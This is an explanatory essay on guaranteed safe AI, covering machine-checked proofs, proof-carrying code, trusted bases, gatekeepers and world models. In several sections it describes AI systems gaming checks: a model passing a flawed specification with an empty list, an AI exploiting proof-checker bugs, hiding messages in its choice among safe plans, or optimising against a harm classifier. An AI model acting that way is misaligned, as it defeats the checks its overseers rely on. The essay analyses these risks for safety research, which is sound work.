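# Guaranteed safe AI and whether machine-checked proofs can replace human understanding

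## What a machine-checked proof shows

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that its behaviour stays within limits people have set. In the strongest case, the guarantee is a mathematical proof. These approaches address the problem of how to justify relying on AI products that lack legibility, meaning that people cannot trace how they work or why they are right. AI systems already write programs and proofs longer than anyone will read, and they may come to design other AI systems, or methods for making AI safe, that no person can follow.

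In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed that powerful AI should run only as software that comes with a proof that it obeys human requirements, and that a short, simple program should check the proof before anything runs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) expanded the proposal into a framework, named this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI", and included guarantees weaker than a full proof, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm. The same idea shaped the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder where David Dalrymple worked.

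A machine-checked proof differs from testing, which looks for failures by trying inputs. A failed test proves that a fault exists, but even a thousand passed tests don't rule out a failure on the next input. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. A formal proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to try. It also differs from interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a trained model. In the 2024 framework, the guarantee holds even if the system cannot be interpreted. Tegmark and Omohundro see interpretability as a preparatory step. They expect neural networks to be too messy inside for easy proofs, so they want tools that turn what a network has learned into ordinary code.

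### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A formal specification is a requirement written in a language exact enough for a computer to reason about. For a program it usually has two halves: a precondition, which lists what the program may assume about its input, and a postcondition, which lists what must hold of its output. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, have a compact example in their collection of tasks for AI models that write code and proof together. The task is to add two binary numbers, each given as a list of 0s and 1s. The precondition is that both inputs contain only 0s and 1s. The postcondition is that the output does too, and that

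str2int(add(v1, v2)) = str2int(v1) + str2int(v2)

where str2int turns a list into the number it stands for. Nothing here fixes how to do the addition. Any method will do, provided the equation holds for all valid inputs of any length. There are infinitely many of those, so no finite set of tests could settle the matter.

A formal proof is a list of statements ending in the one to prove. Each statement is either an axiom, accepted without proof, or a consequence of earlier statements by a fixed rule. For example, one rule lets us conclude "Q" from "P implies Q" and "P". The rules depend only on the shape of the formulas, so a program can confirm every step without understanding the subject. Such a program is called a proof checker, and a proof it accepts is called machine-checked. Formal verification uses these proofs to show that a system meets its specification in every case the mathematics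 covers.

Finding a proof can be very hard. Tegmark and Omohundro describe it as a search through strings of symbols, whose number grows exponentially with their length. With only two symbols, there are 2^40 strings of length 40, about a trillion, and useful proofs are far longer. Splitting the problem into two separate proofs of length 20 reduces the search to 2^20 + 2^20 strings, about two million, but finding the split takes human or artificial skill.

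A proof checker reads the finished proof once, without any search, so its work grows roughly in line with the proof's length. Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a checker of only 300 lines of Python. If the checker is sound, it rejects any invalid proof, regardless of the author's skill or honesty. According to *Lecture 14* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, suits AI-written mathematics because users need to trust only the small core that checks the proofs, not the proofs themselves.

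### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s George Necula, then at Carnegie Mellon University, developed proof-carrying code, a way of accepting software from untrusted sources that relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. The producer delivers a program with a formal proof that it meets a stated specification, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program.

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied machine-checked proofs to packet filters, small programs that pick out the incoming network messages an application needs. Filters run fastest inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but a faulty filter there could corrupt the rest of the system.

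1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. A filter may read only the message and a small scratch area of memory, may write only to the scratch area, may jump only forwards (so that it cannot loop for ever), and must leave certain registers alone.
2. The filter's author writes the program. A tool works backwards through the instructions and computes a formula which, if provable, guarantees that no run of the program breaks the policy.
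3. A theorem prover searches for a proof of the formula, and the author sends program and proof to the kernel.
4. The kernel computes the formula afresh from the code it has received, and checks that the proof is a proof of that formula.

Recomputing the formula in step 4 ties the proof to the code. If someone tampers with the program in transit, the formula will usually change and the old proof will no longer match it. Tampering can go undetected only if the altered program is still provably safe. After one successful check, the filter runs without further supervision.

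Necula and Lee's four filters had between 8 and 47 instructions. When the prover needed no human help, it found a proof in 5 to 10 seconds. The checker, about five pages of C code, checked a proof in 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. Even for programs this small, finding a proof took thousands of times longer than checking it. The filters also ran about ten times faster than equivalents in the standard system, which interpreted each filter and tested its memory accesses as it ran.

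In *Proof-Carrying Code*, published the following year, Necula wrote only that proof checking "is believed to be" much easier than proof generation, and he thought his method of generating proofs was unlikely to scale to programs of realistic size. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI expect AI to remove that obstacle.

The filter experiment also has a different kind of limit, which better provers would not remove. The policy covers memory, registers and termination, but not which messages the filter should select. A filter that discarded every message would therefore satisfy the policy, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

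### The program that returns an empty list

Sorting shows the same gap in a form small enough to work through. Suppose an AI delivers a sorting program with a proof that it always returns a list in ascending order. Formally, for any two positions i < j in the output,

out[i] ≤ out[j]

A program that always returns the empty list meets the condition, because an empty list has no two positions that could be out of order. The proof takes a line or two, and the checker correctly accepts it, but the program is useless. A University of Washington teaching slide, *Another classic mis-specification*, has a variant that overwrites the list with 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is ordered but has nothing to do with the input.

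The specification needs a second condition, that every value occurs as often in the output as in the input. For the input [3, 1, 3], the ordering condition alone allows [], [1, 2, 3] and [7, 7]. If the second condition required only the same values, without counting repeats, [1, 3] would still be allowed even though a 3 is missing. Counting them leaves only [1, 3, 3]. For lists of numbers, the two conditions determine the output completely, so a person who understands them can use any sorting program proved to meet them without reading it, whatever its length and whoever wrote it.

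Even then, the specification sets no limit on time or memory, and it does not require records with the same sorting key, such as letters with the same date, to keep their original order. Only some kinds of proof establish that the program finishes. Necula's theorem, for example, guarantees the right final state only for programs that terminate.

The empty list has also been accepted as a correct answer in practice. Bursuc and colleagues gave language models a task whose specification was meant to require sorting a list and removing duplicates. It said that an item must be in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. The writer presumably wanted two separate requirements, that the output have the same values as the input and that no value repeat, but combining them made the condition circular. If the output is empty, no item is in it and no item occurs in it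 once, so both sides of "exactly when" are false for every item and the condition holds. A model returned the empty list with a short proof, and Lean accepted it. The task file included a sample input with the expected answer, [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123], but only as a comment, which has no effect on the proof. A single ordinary test would have exposed the program, which is a good reason to keep testing even where there are proofs.

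When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of solutions that had passed the checker, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Later papers report similar errors in AI-written specifications. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model should have required two numbers to have no common factor, but required only that they not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes the extreme case, a specification whose whole postcondition is "true". Every program meets this specification, and the verification tool accepts it.

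A proof checker can determine whether someone has proved the statement, but not whether it was the right statement to prove, because the checker has no information about what people wanted from the program. Adding one more line corrects the statement for sorting, but writing the right statement is much harder for a requirement such as not harming people.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that is not itself proved but must be right for a proof to justify confidence. It consists of the proof checker, the axioms, the specification, the model of the system's environment, the hardware, and the unproved software between the program and the hardware.

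The checker is itself a program and can have bugs. Lean's developers fixed two serious ones within a week in July 2026. Either would have let a malicious program make the checker accept a proof of a false statement, and any theorem can be proved from a false statement. Lean's release note of 22 July credits Patrick Hulin with finding the first, with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Ramana Kumar found the second, which Lean described in a note of 28 July. The recommended procedure for checking proofs from untrusted sources protected people from the first bug but not the second.

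The Lean reference manual describes a procedure for checking proofs in cases that include "unaligned AI". A person writes the theorem in a trusted setting. A separate tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation, rechecks it with Lean's own checker, an independent one, or both, and confirms that it proves the theorem the person wrote. Independent checkers help, but they can fail too. Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the Lean bug and an unrelated bug in a second checker. These bugs could be fixed, and a small checker is far easier to get right than a large AI system. Still, a powerful search for anything the checker will accept may find a flaw in the checker instead of a valid proof.

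Axioms need the same care. Necula and Lee used a rule that adding a number and then subtracting it gives back the original value. This is always true for whole numbers, but arithmetic on their processor wraps round at 2^64, so the rule holds only if the original value lies between 0 and 2^64 − 1. They had to include that condition because without it, a flawless checker could have accepted false conclusions about the real machine. Necula admitted that he had chosen his arithmetic rules "a bit haphazardly", adding more as the need arose.

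A proof about a program relies on a mathematical description of the machine that runs it. Necula and Lee left the processor's cache, timing and interrupts out of their description because a complete one would be extremely complex and probably hard to trust. That was reasonable for memory safety, but it meant that their proofs could not rule out, for example, a program that leaks a secret through how long it takes to run. A proof about an AI system that acts outside a computer needs a much wider description, covering how the system's outputs affect people and things around it. Dalrymple and colleagues call this description the world model.

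Finally, a program with proofs can still fail because of the software it runs on. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, links to an article about two faults in a program with Lean proofs. Despite the title, both faults lay outside what the proofs covered. One was in a part of the program that had no specification, and it let an attacker put the program out of service. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ software on which the program depends.

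Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the underlying chips. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proofs to hardware, including proof-checking devices that would erase their own cryptographic keys if they detected tampering. This would reduce what has to be trusted without proof but not eliminate it, because a proof about a chip relies on a model of the chip's physical behavior, and someone has to compare that model with real chips.

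## The argument that people need not understand the system or the proof

In the questions and answers at the end of *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro say that people could not realistically understand proofs about systems as complicated as large language models. They argue that this doesn't matter, because people "only need to understand the specs and the proof verifier". They add that people don't have to find the proof either, since a powerful AI can do that.

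Dalrymple and colleagues make the same claim in a footnote to their scale of verifiers, the components that show how far a system meets its specification. The scale runs from 0, which means no quantitative guarantee, through several kinds of testing to 10. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which includes a formal proof that the probability is zero relative to the world model. Level 10 also requires a proof concise enough for people to read, understand and check. They argue in the footnote that level 9 is nevertheless sufficient for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the checker's simple code.

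Taken literally, the footnote is too strong because it leaves out the specification. Understanding the checker would not have helped anyone notice that an empty list met the sorting specification. Elsewhere in their papers, Tegmark and Omohundro also want people, with AI help, to keep control of writing specifications, and Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model that people can understand. A readable proof can expose a bad specification. Anyone who read "an empty list has no two positions that could be out of order" would have seen the problem at once.

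### Replacing the network or guarding its outputs

The advocates have two designs in mind, and they call for proofs about different things.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful AI systems in use will generally not be neural networks. Networks are very good at learning, they argue, because training can improve them by small adjustments, whereas a search through all possible programs has no such guidance. That advantage ends with training, after which ordinary software that carries out the same algorithm should run just as well. A language model could write the software directly, or a second AI with full access to the trained network could extract it with interpretability tools. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that an AI may need human-level intelligence before it can put all its own knowledge into code, in which case this method would become available only after the dangerous system existed.

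In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, doubted that explicit software would outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, people will keep using opaque networks for those tasks, and the networks' risks will remain.

The other design keeps the opaque network and puts a gatekeeper between it and the world. Suppose an AI plans how to heat a chemical tank that must never get hotter than 80 °C.

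1. People write the specification (the temperature never exceeds 80 °C) and a world model (each minute of heating adds at most 3 °C, and the tank never warms up with the heater off).
2. The tank is at 45 °C. The AI, which cannot switch the heater on itself, proposes ten minutes of heating and attaches a proof that the temperature cannot exceed 45 + 3 × 10 = 75 °C.
3. The gatekeeper checks that the proof is valid and that it is about this plan, this specification and this world model.
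4. If the proof passes, the gatekeeper runs the plan. Otherwise the heater stays off, or a simpler controller that people already trust takes over.

The proof covers ten minutes of heating, and the network that suggested the plan is not part of the proof. After that, the AI has to submit a new plan with a new proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting the period in this way because it makes verification easier. They would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a backup if the measurements stop fitting the world model.

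Any plan from 0 to 11 whole minutes is provably safe, so the AI can still choose among twelve plans. It could use that choice to pass on a hidden message or to serve an aim that the specification does not mention. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has proposed also requiring a proof that no other output meets the specification. The AI could then only give the one correct answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. The corrected sorting specification for lists of numbers already allows only one output. Specifications for most practical tasks allow several, and for those Ammann suggests a cap on the information that the AI's choice can carry.

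### Whether a clever AI could fool the checker

Both designs rest on the premise that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. This is true if the axioms are true and the rules of inference are sound, because then no valid proof of a false statement exists. Safety training is a weaker barrier, since a cleverer attacker may find a way around it. But the premise covers only the reasoning from the axioms to the theorem. An AI could still look for a harmful output that satisfies the specification, or for a fault in the checker or its hardware.

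Advocates argue that people can trust the checker because it is small. A person can read all of Metamath's, for example. But small checkers have bugs too, and Lean's two in July 2026 were not isolated cases. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) points to soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a false statement, in many proof assistants, including Isabelle. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that in 2026 people discovered a short burst of them in Lean's kernel (its core checker), in other checkers for Lean and in other proof assistants.

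A bogus refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, passed two checkers in July. Ramana Kumar had produced it with AI assistance. Paulson concluded that independent checkers add little, because he knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, Leonardo de Moura (2026) gave a more favourable account in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. An AI specialised in cybersecurity had found further programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Kumar's proof had got past nanoda only in a version that was a week old. A second checker therefore helps, provided that people keep it up to date.

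A stronger remedy is to prove the checker correct. De Moura (2026) announced in October, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, that Lean now comes with such a checker, con-leche. The AI model Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can never accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not bugs in the compiler or the runtime software. Breitner's precaution against those was a second version of the checker in another programming language, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in both. The argument is also somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche.

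A hardware fault, such as a flipped bit in memory, could also in principle turn a rejection into an acceptance. Lean's strictest mode includes a kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory. Rerunning the check on a different machine guards against such accidents, but less well against deliberate tampering.

As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. This is reassuring about present models but weak evidence about future ones that might have more to gain from trying.

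Checking also now takes more computing power than the advocates suggested. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who works with Lean, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which consists of 13 million lines of AI-written Lean. The mathematician's own computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. De Moura concedes that the current way of using external checkers does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has passed 50 million lines. People without access to a large computer therefore have to trust someone else's check of such a proof.

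### AI-written proofs that nobody reads

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro were mostly forecasting that AI would be able to find the proofs. They cited an OpenAI system that proved 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and a Meta system that reached 82.6% in 2022. People had already proved all of these theorems. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that AI did not yet have all the capabilities they required, but they expected from the trend that it soon would.

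The forecast has come true for mathematics. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. Staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The agents had the published proof to follow, but AI has also proved previously unproved theorems. In November 2026 Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Breitner reports that mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

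No one will read 43.1 million lines, which raises an old objection. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof through a social process. They read it, explain it to one another, simplify it and use it in other work, which exposes mistakes. The three concluded that proofs of program correctness are too long and tedious for any community to examine this way, and so do not deserve the trust that people place in a mathematical theorem.

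Omohundro answers that the article set computer science back by decades, and he blames the attitude behind it for today's buggy and insecure software. His argument is about the harm of doing without proofs, and it gives no reason to believe a proof that nobody has read.

The classification of finite simple groups gives a better answer, at least about errors. Its human proof had gone through the process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis describe for several decades, but translating it into Lean exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, besides many minor ones. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to work around a flawed argument for one major step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The theorem survived, so the experts had been right to believe it, but the machine was more thorough at finding gaps. OpenAI's release of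 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 supports the same conclusion. By November, three had been withdrawn because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

Readers also judge whether a theorem means what its authors say it means, which a proof checker cannot do. According to Xena, the formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional cases, called sporadic groups. By far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the AI proved it. That is reasonable evidence for a theorem that mathematicians already believed, since a misstated version would probably have been false and impossible to prove. It would be poor evidence for a safety specification, because a mistake in the specification can make it easier to prove.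 In OpenAI's collection, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the main result of the paper it accompanies. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed the checker could easily assume so.

### Proofs about neural networks

AI can write proofs in mathematics, but similar proofs about a large neural network may not be possible. Hatfield-Dodds called model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, "completely intractable to reason about". Even a network with only a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Tools that simplify the problem by treating a computer's rounded arithmetic as exact produce conclusions about a different system from the one that runs.

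Omohundro largely agrees. Methods exist for proving bounds on the behaviour of simpler networks, but he does not expect them to be practical for transformers, the networks behind current language models. He sees this as the reason for having a gatekeeper.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how far proofs about a network depend on understanding it. They trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. The researchers then devised 102 proof strategies, each of which gives a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs.

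They also worked out how the networks do the task. A network gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copies the number it attends to most. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof that uses these facts is much shorter because it can treat many inputs as a single case.

| Proof strategy | What it uses | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
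|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the network's workings | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The network's division into separate paths, and the fact that order hardly matters | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The whole explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic with a cruder estimate of errors | The whole explanation | 2^21 | 34.9% |

A proof without understanding is possible, since brute force gives the network's exact accuracy while treating it as a black box. But Gross and colleagues found brute force feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers, and each further number multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64. A language model that distinguishes 50,000 words and word fragments has about 10^47 possible inputs of length ten. The cubic proof uses some knowledge of the mechanism and needs about four million times less computation than brute force, while guaranteeing an accuracy less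 than five percentage points lower. Across the proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave less of the network's behaviour unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful explanation gave better guarantees.

Shorter proofs also gave weaker guarantees, mainly because of what Gross and colleagues call noise, small effects inside the network that follow no pattern anyone can describe. These effects mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof that doesn't show why must allow for the worst possible combination. When the researchers simplified several parts of the network separately, the worst-case error grew to many times the actual error and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If so, a better prover would not help in those cases, because there would be no short proof to find.

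This was a toy task, and the networks had a single layer and lacked standard components of real language models. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have since extended the method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a way to grade explanations of any network, since a better explanation gives a tighter guarantee and a proof that takes less computation.

In principle, an AI could discover the network's mechanism and use it in a proof without any person understanding it, so the experiment does not show that *people* must understand the network. It does suggest that a practical proof needs a mechanism simple enough to summarise, and a large network may not have one. The gatekeeper avoids this difficulty when the output is a heating plan or an ordinary program, but not when the output is itself a neural network, such as a successor that the AI has designed, because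 the proof must then be about that network.

### The "only path" argument

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is likely the only way to control AI more intelligent than people. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A model is any situation, real or imaginary, in which the axioms hold. A statement with no proof is therefore false in at least one model. Since computers have only finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a powerful AI may well find it.

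The weak point is the step from a model to the actual system. For example, a plan to heat the tank for twelve minutes has no safety proof, because the axioms allow up to 3 °C a minute and the temperature might reach 45 + 36 = 81 °C. As the theorem implies, the plan fails in at least one model, such as a tank that warms by the full 3 °C every minute. But if the real tank never warms by more than 2 °C a minute, it will not get above 69 °C. No AI could then make this plan overheat it, and the proof is missing because the axioms are too weak.

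The argument is valid when the axioms describe a finite machine completely. Either some run of the machine breaks the safety property, or going through all its states proves that none does. But the theorem puts no limit on the length of that proof. A single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, roughly 10^2466, so a proof that lists them could never be written down. A shorter proof may exist, but nothing guarantees it. The lack of a known proof also doesn't show that there is none. The Riemann hypothesis was true throughout the 167 years that mathematicians had no proof of it.

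Omohundro has since argued more cautiously that a complex system without a safety proof is very likely to be unsafe, and that AI systems will become better at finding its weaknesses. The long record of security holes in unverified software supports this engineering claim better than Gödel's theorem does. The claim is a good reason to design critical systems so that proofs about them are feasible, but it does not show that nothing else could work. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, do not claim that either. They recommend using several methods, including testing, and allow that their framework may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees.

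## What people must still understand: the specification and the world model

In the heating example, someone must still know that 80 °C is the right limit and that the tank warms by at most 3 °C a minute, though nobody has to know how the AI chose ten minutes. If the true rate is 4 °C a minute, the plan takes the tank from 45 °C to 85 °C, and the gatekeeper runs the plan anyway because the proof is valid.

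The advocates accept this. In *Safeguarded AI*, the current thesis of the ARIA programme, Ammann (2026) wrote that as AI takes over more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that people need to understand and audit these carefully. Hatfield-Dodds made the same point as a complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He told advocates "you've just moved [the problem] around a bit", because they now have to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time listing what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

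Proofs are still worthwhile if the specification and the world model are easier to understand than the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that they often will be, and point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They also note that outsiders and regulators can debate a written specification, but not a network's weights. But people can write down all the rules of chess because they invented them. They did not invent the human body or the economy, and a world model of either may be harder to understand than the AI.

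### The levels of world models and specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 and safety specifications from 0 to 7, according to how much safety each kind would give if it worked. A level on one scale doesn't correspond to the same level on the other.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | None |
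| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of a pool of human judges |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Logic at the top, with uninterpreted neural components for some human concepts |
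| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI, all audited by people |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalise |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts |

The definitions of level 3 for world models and level 5 for specifications include human audit. Hand-written specifications, at levels 3 and 6, also need an author who understands them. A level 4 world model rests on a proof from physics instead of an expert's opinion, but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that physics alone is not enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe. Level 5 on the world model scale uses no world model. It suits properties such as correct sorting, which don't depend on what happens outside the computer.

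A level 4 specification can put an opaque neural network in the trusted base, which the gatekeeper was supposed to prevent. Suppose that a household robot must never harm anyone, and that a neural network decides which situations count as harm. A proof can then show only that the robot's plan never leads to a situation the network labels as harm. It cannot show that the labels are correct, and nobody can check that by reading the network.

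A capable AI makes the problem worse. Suppose the network wrongly clears one in every million harmful plans. People who proposed plans at random would rarely run into the error, but an AI that searched ten million harmful plans would find about ten that pass. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure may track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once something optimises against it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to stay reliable when the AI is good at planning.

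### What the guarantee is worth when the model may be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to doubts about world models that the guarantee can allow for the model's errors. Suppose a policy is proved safe for n steps relative to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, given that it has been right so far. The model is then right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, and whenever it is, the proof applies. So

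P(safe for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)^n

For 1,000 steps, the bound is about 0.37 if ε is 0.001 and about 0.999 if ε is 0.000001. If each step is a minute of heating, 1,000 steps take less than 17 hours. Over a year, the bound falls to 0.59 even with the smaller ε, and keeping it at 0.999 would require an ε of about two in a billion. The real chance of safety may be higher than the bound, because the model can be wrong without causing harm. For example, the tank might warm by 4 °C in one minute but stay far below the limit.

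The formula doesn't help anyone find ε. The obvious method is to compare the model's predictions with what happens, but then the strength of the proof depends on testing, which the proof was meant to improve on. By a standard statistical rule, showing with 95% confidence that ε is at most one in a million takes about three million steps without an error, or almost six years for the tank at one step per minute. The result also holds only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues make this point about testing when they note that a million safe miles in a self-driving car are weaker evidence if other drivers later become more aggressive around such cars. An AI's plans can change conditions too. A search for plans with safety proofs will also tend to find plans that look safe only because the model is wrong about them, so the error rate on those plans may be far higher than on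 ordinary ones.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer first that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it helps anyone who wants to challenge the assumptions. But making them explicit doesn't supply a value for ε, and without one there is no quantitative guarantee about the real world. Their second answer is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be predicting the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an auditor can't use a model inside an opaque AI. In the same paper, they doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and remark that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

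### Mars landers, cells and cautious models

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique of both founding papers. His main objection was that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and engineers have no complete set of rules for the physical world. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

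Dickson also argued that the most serious threats are too complex to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of a single, deliberately simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its harm. Even a perfect model would need data about its starting point, which are scarce. A Google project took several years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

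Ammann replied that a guarantee needs a sound over-approximation rather than an exact model. This is a cautious model that includes everything the real system might do, and possibly more. The heating model qualifies if the real tank never warms by more than 3 °C a minute, because it then gives an upper limit on the temperature after ten minutes. The same caution deals with incomplete starting data. If the thermometer may be off by 2 °C, the proof can assume that the tank starts at 47 °C, and ten minutes of heating still takes it no higher than 77 °C. To account for human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible behaviours and proving the plan safe for each one.

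A useful model must be cautious enough to include what really happens, but narrow enough to allow some worthwhile action. A model in which the tank might warm by 100 °C a minute is also sound, but it is so cautious that it rules out any heating. If the model must allow for a person who might do anything, including opening a steam valve, no plan is provably safe, not even leaving the heater off.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks this combination is out of reach for the systems that matter, and called the claim that it is feasible "risible". He added that monitoring for anomalies while the system runs is an excellent idea, but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. His point about monitoring goes too far, because the guarantee is conditional on the model and monitoring can check whether the model still holds. But it does show that the conditional guarantee is much weaker than the word "guaranteed"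 suggests.

Ammann's best example of a simplified model is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. The engineers could not model the soft rubber of the bat exactly, so they represented it with three extra springs, which was good enough to train a robot that won some of its matches against people. Ammann acknowledges that nobody had proved a limit on the error of that simplification. The example therefore shows that a rough model can be good enough for table tennis, but not that a model can be both useful and sound.

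The two sides are closer on scope than their language suggests. Ammann recommends the approach for fields that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and considers it a poor fit for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about such closed domains when they defend feasibility, but about powerful general AI when they argue that the work is urgent.

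### The DNA synthesiser

The sharpest disagreement was about machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that an AI designing biochemicals would not synthesise anything unless it was "provably safe for humans", and that DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds read this as a demand to prove that a given sequence is harmless, and said that doing so would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Much of the RNA in the human body is still unidentified, and a proof would have to extend down to the level of quantum chemistry. Dickson estimated that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating the whole body.

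Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic way to tell which sequences are safe. They assumed a list of permitted sequences, drawn up by a biosafety board. The board would sign each approved sequence cryptographically, and the machine would refuse anything without a valid signature. The theorem would then be about the machine:

if the machine makes sequence s, then s carries the board's valid signature

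This is an ordinary problem in computer and hardware security, because the board makes all the biological judgments. Those judgments are not proved. If the board approves a harmful sequence by mistake, the machine will make it, and the proof will still be correct. The list also blocks harmless new sequences until the board has reviewed them. Omohundro accepts this delay because he thinks whoever wants to make something new should have to show that it is safe.

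The critics' stronger reading does have a basis in the 2024 paper, which Omohundro co-wrote. One of the paper's examples is a "bioengineering agent" that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative bound. The world model for this example is the relationship between molecular structures and disease, which is the kind of knowledge that Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson said nobody has. Elsewhere the paper proposes machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is much closer to Omohundro's list.

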